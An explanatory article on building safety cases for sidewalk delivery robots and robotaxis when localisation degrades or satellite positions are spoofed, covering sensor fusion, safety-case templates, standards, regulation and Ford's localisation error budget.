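# Safety cases for delivery robots and driverless vehicles when sensors degrade or position signals are falsified

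## How robots find their position, how that fails, and what a safety case is

Sidewalk delivery robots are wheeled cargo boxes that travel among pedestrians with no person at the controls. Driverless road vehicles carry goods or passengers, and the most familiar is the robotaxi, a passenger car that a company runs as a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. Both are in commercial use. Serve Robotics, an American operator, had over 2,000 sidewalk robots at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report to investors. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports more than 200 million miles of driving.

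Delivery robots and driverless vehicles depend on localisation, which means estimating their own position and heading. A machine that gets its position wrong can brake, steer and detect pedestrians correctly and still end up on a road where it should not be. Before and during deployment, developers therefore have to make a safety case, a written argument that the machine stays acceptably safe when its sensors degrade or someone feeds it a false position.

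### What each sensor contributes

Suppose a delivery robot collects a meal from a restaurant on a street lined with tall buildings, travels two blocks along the sidewalk, crosses one road and stops at an apartment door. A robotaxi picks up a passenger outside the same restaurant and drives the same two blocks.

On both trips, positioning can begin with a receiver that picks up signals from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo. Each satellite broadcasts its own location and a timing code, and the receiver converts the signal's travel time into a distance. Three distances would fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cheap oscillators in ordinary receivers drift by the equivalent of hundreds of metres per second, so the receiver needs a fourth satellite to solve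 for its clock error along with its three coordinates. The result is an absolute position, meaning a place on the Earth. It can be accurate to a few centimetres under open sky with corrections from a nearby reference station.

Wheel sensors and an inertial measurement unit (a package of accelerometers and gyroscopes) update the position estimate between satellite fixes. They work in tunnels, in fog and at night, and give readings many times a second, but their errors accumulate. If the software has the wheel's diameter wrong by one per cent, the estimate drifts by a metre for every hundred metres travelled. Errors from accelerometers grow faster because the software must add up their readings twice to get a distance: a constant bias of 0.01 metres per second squared produces an error of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Saleh and colleagues class these measurements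 as relative, because they describe movement since a starting point, and an absolute source must correct them from time to time.

Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can track a robot's movement relative to its surroundings without a stored map. Visual SLAM, for example, estimates motion from camera images while building a map, and its position estimate drifts much as one based on wheel rotation does. With a stored map, cameras and lidar give an absolute position, because the software can search the map for the place that matches what the sensors detect.

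The robotaxi relies heavily on this second method. Waymo surveys an area before its cars operate there, down to kerbs and crosswalks, and the car matches live sensor data to that survey so it doesn't rely on GPS alone. Waymo (2020) compared such maps to memory and said they help in tunnels and between skyscrapers. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes the steps for a university-style research car. The team first builds a three-dimensional point map of the area and marks lanes and sidewalks on it by hand. While the car is driving, software compares each new lidar scan with the map and adjusts the estimated position to find the best fit. The search starts from a position based on satellite and inertial data, after the team has made sure reception is clear at start-up.

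Sidewalk robots use the same methods but rely more on the cheaper ones. Starship says that computer vision and GPS together locate its robot "down to the inch", though this is the company's own figure. Coco Robotics uses visual positioning from Niantic Spatial, a spin-off from the company behind Pokémon GO, to help on city routes where GPS drifts, according to TechRepublic's *Delivery Robots Hit Streets Backed by Niantic’s Pokémon GO-Era Mapping*.

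### Weighing the sensors against each other

Halfway down the block the robot's computer holds several estimates of one position, and they disagree. Sensor fusion combines them. The usual method gives each estimate a weight of 1/σ², where σ (sigma) is its stated uncertainty, the software's own figure for the typical size of its error. For two sensors the fused position is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

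and the fused uncertainty is 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). If the errors are independent and the stated uncertainties are right, no other weighted average does better. A Kalman filter, the commonest fusion method in vehicles, repeats this weighing at every time step, with the prediction from wheels and inertial sensors as one of its inputs.

The fused position depends heavily on the uncertainty stated for each sensor. Suppose a robot is 2 metres from a building wall, on a sidewalk 4 metres wide. Matching camera images to the map gives 2 metres, with a stated uncertainty of 1 metre. The satellite receiver gives 6 metres, with a stated uncertainty of 4 metres. The camera estimate gets sixteen times the weight, so the fused position is 2.2 metres, close to the true position. If the receiver's stated uncertainty were half a metre instead, the fused position would be 5.2 metres, out in the roadway, yet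 the fused uncertainty would fall from about 1 metre to 0.45. The uncertainty can fall while the error grows because the formula does not include the 4-metre disagreement between the sensors. Practical filters usually add a gate, a rule that rejects any measurement too far from the prediction, but a gate catches sudden jumps better than slow drift.

Fusion helps a great deal when the uncertainty estimates are roughly right. Dubiner, Ren and Manduchi (2026), in *Accurate Pedestrian Tracking in Urban Canyons*, sent a walker with an iPhone along six routes in downtown San Francisco, each between 309 and 644 metres long. Satellite positioning alone put the walker on the correct sidewalk for 47% of footsteps. Adding inertial sensing and a street map raised that to 80% and cut the 90th-percentile error from 48.2 metres to 20.5. These percentages do not carry over to delivery fleets, because a robot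 with a better antenna and a lidar should beat a phone, and because the researchers set the starting point of the fused track by hand. Tall buildings are still a problem for delivery robots, however.

### Four conditions that a safety argument must keep apart

A receiver may lose satellite signals in a tunnel or a covered bus station and be unable to compute a position. Jamming, which is radio interference that drowns out the signals, has the same effect. The software detects the loss at once and can continue with wheel sensors, inertial sensors and map matching, but the position error grows. Engineers can test this by disconnecting the receiver and measuring how fast the position drifts, then set a distance after which the machine has to stop.

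When a signal is noisy, readings scatter around the true position and the receiver reports a correspondingly large uncertainty. The weighting scheme is designed for this situation. The machine's position estimate becomes less accurate, but the software has a reasonable estimate of how much.

A signal can also be wrong while the receiver reports a small uncertainty, even without an attacker. For example, if a tower blocks the direct path from a satellite and the signal reflects off a glass facade across the street, the measured distance is too long. *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (2026) ranks blocked and reflected signals among the dominant sources of urban error and describes them as difficult to predict. A receiver can compare measurements from different satellites and drop one that disagrees with the rest, but buildings tend to block a whole sector of the sky, so several measurements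 are wrong together. *Tram Positioning with Map-Enabled GNSS Data Reconciliation* (2025) warns that the position can then be far off while the residuals, the leftover disagreements between satellites, stay small.

Qian, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CredibleDFGO*, call the uncertainty that receivers state "often unreliable in urban canyons" and note that the mistake carries over into the fusion weights and the logic that raises alerts. They trained a positioning method to get both the position and its uncertainty right, and most of the gain was in the uncertainty. In Mong Kok, a dense district of Hong Kong, the average horizontal error fell only from 13.77 to 11.68 metres, while a penalty score for errors that the stated uncertainty fails to cover fell from 40.63 to 6.59. *Towards Networked One Search Agent Systems* (2026) tested a filter that located Wi-Fi devices from satellite-referenced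 measurements and found horizontal errors four to five times the stated uncertainty. Its explanation also applies to vehicles: satellite errors change little from one moment to the next, so averaging many readings lowers the filter's stated uncertainty without making it more accurate.

Finally, an attacker can transmit imitation satellite signals that make a receiver report a false position, which is called spoofing. To the fusion software, this can look just like a reflection off a tower, because both can produce a plausible position with a small stated uncertainty. But in spoofing, a person chooses the size, direction and timing of the error.

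Sensor degradation is a loss of sensing quality that no attacker caused, for instance from glare, dirt or blocked satellites. Saleh and colleagues list darkness, heavy rain, snow and fog as problems for cameras; lidar copes with darkness but not with that weather. In thick fog, a camera gives the software little to match, and the software can detect that. But when a camera faces one of two nearly identical shopfronts, the software may match the image very closely to the wrong one.

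Software can detect missing or noisy signals, so a safety case can rely on how the robot responds to them. A wrong signal that appears reliable, whether natural or planted, triggers no such response, because the robot neither loses its position fix nor registers the growing uncertainty that would make it slow down. Spoofing also has no natural frequency for engineers to measure. They can drive a street a thousand times and count how often reflections cause a five-metre error, but a count of days without an attack is little help in predicting the next one, because attackers respond to opportunity and to the defences they find.

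The obvious remedy is to check the satellite position against an independent source, but a different sensor is not necessarily independent. According to *BEVMAPMATCH* (2026), most camera methods for places with poor reception still use a satellite position as their starting position and search only a small area around it. *Spotter* (Valls and Sanchez-Riera, 2026) makes a similar criticism of map matching and proposes recognising building facades with known coordinates instead. If the starting position is two streets off, the camera system may search the wrong street and return the best match it finds there. The two sensors then agree, but their agreement is not evidence that the position is correct. A safety argument that counts the camera as a separate safeguard has to show how the camera search starts and how it recovers from a bad starting position.

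### Claim, evidence and assumption

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice developed in British chemical plants in the 1980s and became standard for autonomous vehicles after the American standard UL 4600 appeared in 2020. UL 4600 requires a valid case that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment", as quoted in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024). *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that international regulation also requires a safety argument for type approval, the official clearance for a vehicle model.

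The stated setting is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the developer designed the machine to operate, such as particular streets, speeds and weather. For that domain, the argument breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until test results, analyses or records can support each of them directly. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that a collection of test reports is not a safety case. Someone must also explain how the reports show an absence of unreasonable risk, and whether the assumptions behind them still hold once the vehicle is in service.

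For the delivery robot, a fragment might run:

- Claim: the robot stops before the kerb whenever its position is too uncertain for a safe crossing.
- Evidence: in 500 test approaches with weakened satellite reception, it stopped every time.
- Assumption: whenever the real position error grows, the stated uncertainty grows with it.

The evidence is decent but limited. Zero failures in 500 independent trials supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.6% per approach, which may or may not be low enough for a robot that makes dozens of approaches a day. The assumption is weaker because the tests used weak signals, which raise the stated uncertainty. Beside a glass tower or under a spoofing attack, the real error can grow while the stated uncertainty stays the same. All 500 results would then still be true, but they would no longer support the claim. Wagner and Carlan call an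 argument valid if accepting its premises gives enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound only if the premises are also true.

The San Francisco experiment shows how a false premise can make a positioning system less accurate. In one version, Dubiner and colleagues programmed the software to assume that a pedestrian is never in the roadway outside a marked crosswalk, but the walker crossed elsewhere nine times on the test routes. Because of this assumption, the fused system found the correct sidewalk for only 30% of footsteps, compared with 47% for satellites alone, despite having more sensors and a better map.

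Because premises can stop being true after launch, Wagner and Carlan attach safety performance indicators to the claims. The operator measures these quantities in service to check whether each claim still holds. For the kerb example, a useful indicator would be how often the camera position and the satellite position differ by more than a metre while both have a small reported uncertainty. Their framework is one of several published templates for safety arguments.

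### Four standards and one receiver

Four standards divide the work, and the robotaxi's satellite receiver is enough to show how.

- ISO 26262 deals with faults in a road vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A cracked antenna cable or a crashed receiver chip belongs here.
- ISO 21448 deals with hazards from a system that works as built but whose abilities fall short of the situation. The receiver is healthy, the tower reflects the signal, and the position is wrong anyway.
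- ISO/SAE 21434 deals with cybersecurity engineering, which means attacks. Spoofing and jamming come in through this door.
- UL 4600 deals with the safety case as a whole. Loba and colleagues stress that it gives criteria for judging a finished case and no procedure for building one.

The same five-metre error can therefore fall under three different standards, and often three different teams, depending on its cause. The vehicle's planner receives only the error, not the cause. If the fault team assumes that the security team handles false positions, and the security team assumes that a fusion filter will reject them, only someone who reads the whole argument will see the gap. The three ISO standards are written for road vehicles, so the maker of a sidewalk robot mostly borrows their methods rather than following every requirement exactly.

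### How the two machines differ

Serve's current robots reach 11 miles per hour, while the robotaxi moves at the speed of traffic and weighs around two tonnes. As a rough comparison, a loaded 100-kilogram sidewalk robot at 11 miles per hour has about 1.2 kilojoules of kinetic energy, and a 2,200-kilogram car at 30 miles per hour has nearly 200. A localisation error in the robotaxi can kill directly. A sidewalk robot can knock somebody over, but much of its danger comes from where it goes, since drivers may hit or swerve around a slow, low machine in a traffic lane. The distinction between the two types of vehicle is also becoming less clear, as Coco's newest robot uses streets and bike lanes at up to 13 miles per hour.

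Delivery robots on sidewalks rely more on remote staff than robotaxis do. Serve Robotics has supervisors who watch the fleet over mobile connections and can help at intersection crossings, with one person covering several robots. The company also designed the robot to override a supervisor's command if it would cause a collision, which suggests that the company does not treat the human as the last safeguard. Coco says its new model can operate without remote drivers. A safety case that relies on a supervisor must also assume that the video link works at the crossing and that the supervisor can tell from the picture that the robot's map position is wrong. At traffic speed, a remote supervisor rarely has time to step in, so robotaxis carry their backups on board. Waymo's cars have two inertial systems that check each other and a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails.

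Stopping is the usual minimal risk condition, the state a machine enters when it cannot continue safely. Stopping on an open sidewalk does little harm, and Serve fits its robots with mechanical brakes that engage automatically if power or computing fails. But a robot that stops halfway over a crossing is left in front of traffic when the lights change, and one that stops on a kerb ramp can block a wheelchair user, a risk Serve acknowledges in its annual report. A robotaxi that stops abruptly in a live lane risks a collision from behind and may hold up other traffic, including ambulances. A rule to stop when in doubt therefore has to specify where stopping is safe, and a machine with an unreliable position estimate will find it hard to determine whether it is in such a place.

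A sidewalk robot hardly needs an absolute position for most of its trip. Its cameras and ultrasonic sensors detect the pavement and the people on it, and a three-metre error along the block at worst makes it turn late. Position matters more at crossings. Serve programs its robots to cross only at controlled intersections and only on a "walk" signal, so the software must identify the intersection and work out which of several visible lights applies to the robot.

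Satellite positioning is a poor guide to which side of a kerb a robot is on, because buildings on both sides of a street block the satellites to the left and right, making position less accurate across the street than along it. Dubiner and colleagues measured median errors of 8.1 metres across and 6.2 metres along. The across-street error is the more dangerous because the traffic lies in that direction. Fusion reduced it to 3.1 metres, still about the width of a sidewalk. A camera can often detect the drop at a kerb, but at a ramp the sidewalk slopes smoothly into the road, so the robot may have to rely on its map to find the boundary.

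The boundary of a robot's permitted area is a line of coordinates in a database and isn't marked on the ground, so cameras help the robot detect it only if the robot can match their images to a map. A robot with a false position can cross the boundary while passing every obstacle check, and it then operates outside the conditions its safety case covers.

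## Building the argument from published templates

A developer can start from a published template to argue that a false position will not lead a robot out of its permitted area. A template supplies the structure of the argument, usually as a diagram of claims with blanks for the machine's hazards, limits and evidence. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, covers eight stages of development. The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework by Wagner and Carlan grew out of their company's work with makers of driverless cars and trucks. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a third set of templates at Adelard, a London safety consultancy, for the British defence laboratory Dstl.

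All three are general-purpose, and none works through an argument about position in its text. They differ most in how they treat operation outside the planned conditions and after launch.

| | Hawkins and colleagues (SACE) | Wagner and Carlan (Open Autonomy) | Bloomfield and colleagues (Adelard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating context | A model of every feature that affects safety, plus the scenarios it allows | A design domain named in the top claim | The system, its surroundings and the outside services it relies on |
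| Hazardous scenarios | Situation, state of the environment and the machine's decision | Hazard analysis, then a fault tree with rates | Hazards, causes and possible controls, reviewed by qualified staff |
| Out-of-context operation | Recognising the boundary, crossing it safely, keeping risk low beyond it | No separate treatment in the text | Guards that detect departure from a safe envelope, then a recovery action |
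| Security | No stage for it | Planned | Threat model out of scope |
| After release | Out of scope | Indicators attached to claims | A template for managing change |
| Position | GPS and localisation in one example | Satellite positioning absent from the list of sensors | GPS as an aid and as a shared cause of failure |

### What the templates ask for

SACE begins with the operating context, and much of its advice there is about how much detail to include. An office robot's model might list "walls", but lidar can miss a translucent wall, so the model has to record what the walls are made of. Too much detail, however, produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. A delivery robot's developer has to make the same choice about streets. "City sidewalk, dry, daytime" leaves out the buildings' height and the glass in their facades, which largely determine whether a satellite position is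 reliable. A workable model might grade each crossing by how much sky is visible and how distinctive its surroundings look to a camera. Bloomfield and colleagues add that vehicles may depend on shared services, such as global positioning and maps, that the operator does not control.

SACE analyses hazardous scenarios by comparing the true state of the world with the state that the machine's software registers. In its worked example, a robot follows a path with an object in the way. If the software registers no object and the robot carries on at full speed, it hits the object. Hawkins and colleagues leave the software's error out of the definition of the hazardous scenario because they treat it as only a possible cause. The same approach works for position errors. If a robot at a kerb drives on while traffic is moving, the hazardous scenario is the same whether the position error came from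 reflections off a glass tower or from a forged signal.

Engineers look for causes at a later stage, when they go through the design with a list of guidewords such as "more", "less" and "other than" and ask what each would mean for every component. SACE suggests adding "Erroneous but Credible" to the list. A false position with a small stated uncertainty fits that description, so a team that applies the guideword to the position estimate should find the problem even though SACE never discusses it. SACE mentions GPS only once, in a sample vehicle design with components "such as camera, LIDAR and GPS".

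Wagner and Carlan also want rates. For each hazard, their safety case refers to a quantitative fault tree, a diagram that combines the frequencies of causes into a frequency for the hazard. Suppose a robot's position error is too large at one crossing in 1,000, and its checks miss one in 100 of those errors. If the two failures are unrelated, the robot enters the road wrongly once in 100,000 crossings. A fleet of 2,000 robots making 40 crossings each per day would do this five or six times a week. The tree also shows which number the operator needs to improve, and road data can later confirm or correct each estimate. Satellite positioning would be an obvious branch, but the paper doesn't name it among its examples of vehicle sensors, which are "cameras, radars, and lidars".

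SACE is the most demanding of the three on out-of-context operation. The developer has to show that the machine recognises the boundary of its domain, can cross it safely, and follows a strategy to minimise risk once outside. Recognition can fail by being late, being wrong, or switching back and forth. SACE allows a proxy for conditions the machine cannot sense directly. For example, a car can treat the rapid setting of its rain-sensing wipers as a sign that the rain is too heavy for automated driving.

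The natural proxy for a geographical boundary is the position estimate, which may be wrong. SACE recommends working to a smaller domain than the permitted one. A three-metre margin absorbs a three-metre error, but it does little against an attacker who chooses the size of the error. The argument therefore needs a cue that does not come from the position estimate, such as a kerb, a recognised building or the distance travelled since the last confirmed landmark. SACE also advises that monitors should be independent of the components they check but "may take the same inputs". This advice needs similar care, because if a position monitor uses the same satellite signal as the system it checks, one false signal can defeat both.

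The Adelard templates come closest to addressing this problem. They describe a safety monitor with three kinds of guard, which check the environment, the internal health of the machine-learning component, and that component's behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues list GPS among the common causes that could make a sensor and its guard fail together. They also give an example of a plausible claim, that a "GPS guard" cuts false traffic-light detections by 80%. Presumably the guard discards detections where the map shows no light, so a falsified position could make it discard a correct detection.

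SACE covers only work done before deployment, whereas much of the Open Autonomy framework concerns what happens afterwards. Wagner and Carlan accept that a company cannot have enough crash data before launch to prove its vehicles safe. They base the decision to launch on engineering rigour, validation, safety culture and a commitment to monitor, an approach they call positive trust balance. If road data contradict a claim, the operator investigates and may have to ground the fleet. A developer could reasonably use SACE for the design and the Open Autonomy framework for operation, but would still have to write the part of the argument about position.

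### An argument for one road crossing

SACE advises writing system-level requirements as behaviour visible from outside the machine. For the delivery robot approaching the road on its two-block trip, the top claim is therefore about where the robot goes, not how accurate its receiver is.

Top claim: the robot does not enter the carriageway, the part of the road that vehicles use, on a wrong position.

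- Error bound: in normal conditions, the position error stays small enough for a safe crossing.
- Detection: the robot detects a lost or falsified position before it passes the kerb.
- Response: what the robot does next is safe.
- Checks in service: the operator verifies that the assumptions behind the other claims still hold.

A position is "wrong" if its error exceeds the alert limit, the largest error that is still safe for the manoeuvre.

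Whoever makes a claim should support it with evidence and say in advance what findings would make them give it up. Bloomfield and colleagues call such a finding a defeater and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a video of the robot in a traffic lane. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim that may still be true. For example, engineers might discover that the reference system in their accuracy tests used the same satellite signals as the robot, so both were wrong in the same way and the recorded error was small.

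#### The error bound

The evidence for the error bound comes from repeated approaches to every crossing in the area, measured against surveyed points on the ground. The runs should cover different times of day, because the satellites move and a building blocks different ones at noon than at six. Results should be reported for each crossing, because a combined total can hide a bad one. Suppose engineers make 500 approaches, ten at each of 50 crossings, and never see an excessive error. If one crossing beside a glass tower produces an excessive error on one approach in five, there is an 11% chance that all ten runs there succeed.

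A single approach to a crossing would rebut the claim for that crossing if the error exceeded the alert limit while the stated uncertainty was small. The operator could then route robots around the crossing, which would shrink the operational design domain but leave the rest of the argument still valid.

The word "normal" also needs a definition. Otherwise the accuracy tests and the tests for jamming and spoofing may both leave out reflections off towers. The Adelard method deals with such gaps through a side claim, which justifies how the main claim is split up. Here the side claim is that every cause of position error in the area falls under either the error bound or the detection claim.

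#### Detection before the kerb

Detection has to happen while the robot still has room to stop. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 1.5 metres during a one-second check and another 0.75 metres while braking gently at 1.5 metres per second squared. It must therefore begin the check at least 2.25 metres before the kerb. At 11 miles per hour, with the same check time and braking, the distance is about 13 metres.

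That calculation assumes the robot can tell how far away the kerb is. If it takes the distance from its map position, a false position can delay the check until the robot is already in the road. The check therefore needs another trigger, such as a camera that detects the ramp or the textured paving that many cities lay at crossings. In the simplest design, the robot stops whenever its cameras detect a possible road edge and waits until the check is complete.

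Engineers can gather evidence by replaying recorded trips with altered position data. The alterations should include a complete loss of signal, a sudden jump, a slow drift, and an offset present from startup. The startup offset is easy to leave out and hard to detect because nothing changes during the trip. For each alteration, engineers measure how far the robot travels before it reacts. They also need to count alarms on unaltered trips, since Bloomfield and colleagues warn that an overzealous guard can itself cause unsafe behaviour. A robot that often stops for no reason obstructs pedestrians, and its supervisors may get used to telling it to continue.

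A drift that reaches the alert limit without an alarm rebuts the detection claim. The most likely undercutting defeater is a hidden dependence between the position estimate and the check, such as a camera search that starts from the satellite position. Such dependence can have a large effect. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that five independent sensors, each with 90% precision and recall, reach 99.1% by majority vote. If a shared fault misled all five in 2% of cases, the majority would be wrong about 2.8% of the time instead of 0.9%, and adding more sensors with the same weakness could not bring that below 2%.

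#### A safe response

For the response, SACE offers the reduced operating domain, a smaller set of conditions in which the machine may continue after a fault. Its example is a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors and continues at low speed to a safe place. Similarly, a delivery robot that cannot confirm its position could still travel along its current block, but not cross a road. In the sentence pattern that SACE recommends, the requirement might read, "If the position check fails, then the robot shall remain on the sidewalk and clear of the ramp."

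The robot could also ask a remote supervisor for help. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who took over from an automated car needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily, and they expect monitoring to be harder from a distance. A robot at walking pace crosses a ten-metre road in about seven seconds. A supervisor can therefore approve a crossing while the robot waits, but can't be relied on to take control in time if something goes wrong partway across. The supervisor should also use the camera picture to judge the robot's location, since a map display would show the false position.

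The top claim has a gap because a robot that enters the road with a correct position and loses it partway across has not violated the claim, even though it is in front of traffic. The response therefore needs a rule for that case, and finishing the crossing by camera will usually be safer than stopping. Engineers should test a position failure at each stage of the crossing, including the moment when the signal changes. A single run would rebut the claim if the robot halted in a lane, or if the false position jumped sideways and the robot turned into traffic to get back to its planned route.

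#### Checks in service

Once the robots are in service, the operator needs safety performance indicators, such as disagreements between the detected kerb and the mapped one, that would reveal a failing assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend periodic reviews that compare the assumed frequency of each hazard with its frequency in the operator's records.

If the robot saves data only when an alarm goes off, the logs can show false alarms but not missed ones. The operator also has to take a random sample of uneventful crossings and have someone compare the video with the recorded position. One sampled crossing with a wrong position and no alarm would defeat the detection claim, even if no one was hurt or complained.

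A change to the street or the robot can weaken the evidence from earlier tests even if no incident occurs. A new glass building alters the reflections at a crossing, and a software update may alter how much the robot relies on each sensor. Each change should prompt new tests of the crossings it affects. The Adelard templates suggest releasing updates to part of a fleet at a time, which limits the harm from a bad update but means that robots run different versions at the same time. The logs have to record each robot's version, or the operator will average the results of a good version with those of a bad one.

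### Whether security belongs in the same argument

The crossing argument treats a falsified position as one more thing to detect, whereas many safety engineers would put attacks in a separate document. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), a guide for people who review British trials of self-driving vehicles, distinguishes an operational safety case, a system safety case and a security case. Wagner and Carlan acknowledge that their framework "does not yet consider security assurance" and plan to add a cybersecurity strategy, which would bring security into the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues list a missing or unsuitable threat model as a possible defeater of their monitor but leave the remedy out of scope. They refer to PAS 11281, a British code of practice that Adelard developed, for the interaction between security and safety.

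The best reason to cover safety and security in a single argument is that decisions about one affect the other. Suppose the safety team finds that its robots stop too often beside tall buildings, and loosens the check that compares satellite and camera positions. There are fewer false alarms and fewer robots blocking the sidewalk, but an attacker can now shift the satellite position further before the check triggers. In a single argument, the loosened threshold appears under both the false-alarm evidence and the falsification evidence, so a reviewer can see the tradeoff. With two documents, each team may be able to show that its own case is still in order, even though the change has made falsification easier.

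One argument for separation is that safety and security evidence go out of date differently. A measurement of reflections at a crossing stays useful until the street, the satellites or the robot changes, but a claim that attackers can't produce a certain effect may fail on the day someone publishes a new method. Bloomfield and colleagues note that new vulnerabilities appear continuously and that some security monitoring has to be continuous too, whereas safety reviews tend to be periodic. Attacks also have no stable frequency to enter in a fault tree. A company may also want to publish its safety case to earn public trust, which it could hardly do if the document listed every known weakness.

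The usual compromise is to write separate safety and security cases and link them through assumptions. Wagner and Carlan propose a similar link between the case for an automated driving system and the whole-vehicle case it has to fit inside. They recommend an interface that lists what each case assumes and guarantees. A security case could guarantee, for example, that a falsified signal cannot move the accepted position by more than two metres without an alarm within one second. The safety case would assume this and show that two metres and one second are tolerable at the kerb.

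This compromise is sound if the assumption is that specific. "The satellite signal is authentic" would be a poor link because it removes the hazard from the safety case and gives engineers nothing to test. Engineers can test a figure in metres and seconds, and if a new attack breaks it, the operator knows which safety claim has lost its support. The details of attacks can stay in the security case, but the safety case should still cover the false position, since SACE's hazardous scenario is the same whatever the cause.

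### Where the law requires a safety case

Under the British government's code of practice for automated vehicle trials, which is non-statutory guidance, organisations should prepare a safety case before they test on public roads. Zenzic's guide covers trials of this kind but not commercial deployment. For commercial use, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to be able to drive itself safely and legally, and leaves much of the detail on evidence to later regulations. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, had recommended that companies submit a safety case when they apply for authorisation.

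The European Union approves fully automated vehicles under Regulation 2022/1426. Wagner and Carlan cite it for its explicit performance requirements and its guidance on deriving test scenarios. The manufacturer must document its safety concept and let the approval authority assess its safety management. These requirements cover much of what a safety case contains, although the regulation does not prescribe a tree of claims and evidence like York's. The United Nations rules on automated driving systems, drafted for adoption in 2026, explicitly require a safety case, but they apply only in countries that adopt them.

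American requirements vary by state. California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed in April 2025 to make a safety case part of the application for a driverless permit. Under a law passed the same year, Texas asks companies to state that their vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. Regulators can hold a company to that statement, but it contains no argument or evidence for them to examine.

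Sidewalk robots usually fall under different laws. Many American states regulate them as "personal delivery devices", limiting their weight and speed and setting rules on brakes, lights, identification and insurance. In the European Union, a delivery robot would generally count as machinery, so its maker must assess the risks and keep a technical file. Neither requires a structured safety case, and no jurisdiction appears to require one specifically for sidewalk robots. A company would normally write the crossing argument by choice, or because a city, insurer or customer asked for it.

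## How much position error is safe: Ford's error budget

Testing a claim that a robot's position error "stays small enough for a safe crossing" requires knowing how many metres of error are tolerable and how often a larger error may go unnoticed. In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Reid, Houts and colleagues, then at Ford, worked out both limits for cars on American roads. They derived the tolerable error from the widths of lanes and vehicles, and the frequency from a target for fatal crashes. Saleh and colleagues still listed the results as requirements in their 2026 survey.

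### From fatal crashes to failures per hour

US roads had 1.18 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2016. US airlines averaged 0.025 over the same distance between 2010 and 2015, and Reid and colleagues took that rate as the goal for driverless cars. They call this a hundredfold improvement, but their figures give a factor of about fifty. The target is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile, or one in five billion miles, after converting from deaths to fatal crashes and rounding down.

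Four steps lead from that target to the localisation system:

1. Most failures kill nobody. About one reported road crash in 172 is fatal, and the paper assumes one in 100 to be cautious. The target therefore allows 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile.
2. The car's mechanical and electrical systems get half of that allowance and the driving system gets the other half, so each may fail 10⁻⁸ times per mile. Crash records suggest that ordinary vehicle parts already come close, at 3.8 × 10⁻⁸.
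3. Localisation gets a tenth of the driving system's share, 10⁻⁹ failures per mile. Its share is small because a wrong position passes into planning and from there into steering and braking.
4. Multiplying by speed turns miles into hours. Between 10 and 85 miles per hour the result runs from 10⁻⁸ to 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and the paper keeps the stricter end.

The first two steps amount to one equation, in which the target equals the share of failures that kill, multiplied by the total failure rate:

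2 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻² × (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸)

The final figure, one failure in 100 million hours, matches the strictest hardware target in ISO 26262. This only weakly confirms the figure, because the paper rounds to powers of ten along the way and describes its split between subsystems as one possible choice. A different split could easily change the figure by a factor of ten.

No developer can prove a rate this low by driving. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per mile would take about three billion miles without a failure, roughly fifteen times the 200 million miles Waymo has reported. The car's position would also have to be checked against an accurate reference throughout, because a large position error doesn't always cause a crash. Reid and colleagues expect that test fleets of reasonable size might need decades, and suggest that certification will need other methods.

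### From lane width to metres

The alert limit comes from geometry. Reid and colleagues define a car as "safe" when it is known to be inside its lane. On a straight freeway, the lane is 3.6 metres wide and the widest passenger vehicle is 2.1 metres, which leaves 0.75 metres on each side.

Curves take some of that away, because a rigid car can't bend with the road. The paper draws a rectangle around the car, *x* metres wide and *y* metres long, to represent everywhere the car might be given its position error. In a lane of width *w* whose centreline has radius *r*, the widest rectangle that fits is

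x = √((r + w/2)² − (y/2)²) + w/2 − r

The lateral alert limit is half the difference between *x* and the car's width. The longitudinal limit, for errors along the road, is half the difference between *y* and the car's length. A longer rectangle has to be narrower to fit the curve, so allowing more error along the road means allowing less across it.

On freeways the team set the longitudinal limit at 1.5 metres, which is accurate enough to find an exit ramp. For a vehicle 5.8 metres long, *y* is then 8.8 metres. In a curve with a radius of 150 metres, the formula gives an *x* of 3.54 metres and a lateral limit of 0.72 metres, only three centimetres less than on a straight road.

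A local street may have lanes 3.0 metres wide and a curve radius of 20 metres. The clearance is only 0.45 metres on a straight stretch, and the curve reduces that by another 0.12 metres. When a car makes a right-angled turn, its position error along the first street becomes an error across the second. Reid and colleagues therefore set the limits along and across the street equal, at 0.33 metres.

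Heading errors use up part of these limits, since a car at a slight angle takes up more of the lane. The condition for staying inside is

lateral error + (longitudinal error + vertical error + half the car's length) × angular error ≤ lateral alert limit

with the angle in radians. An angular error of 1.5 degrees on the freeway uses 0.15 metres and leaves 0.57 for position. Local streets can't spare that much, so the paper allows only half a degree there, which uses 0.04 metres and leaves 0.29.

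| Largest passenger vehicles | Freeway | Local street |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral alert limit | 0.57 m | 0.29 m |
| Longitudinal alert limit | 1.40 m | 0.29 m |
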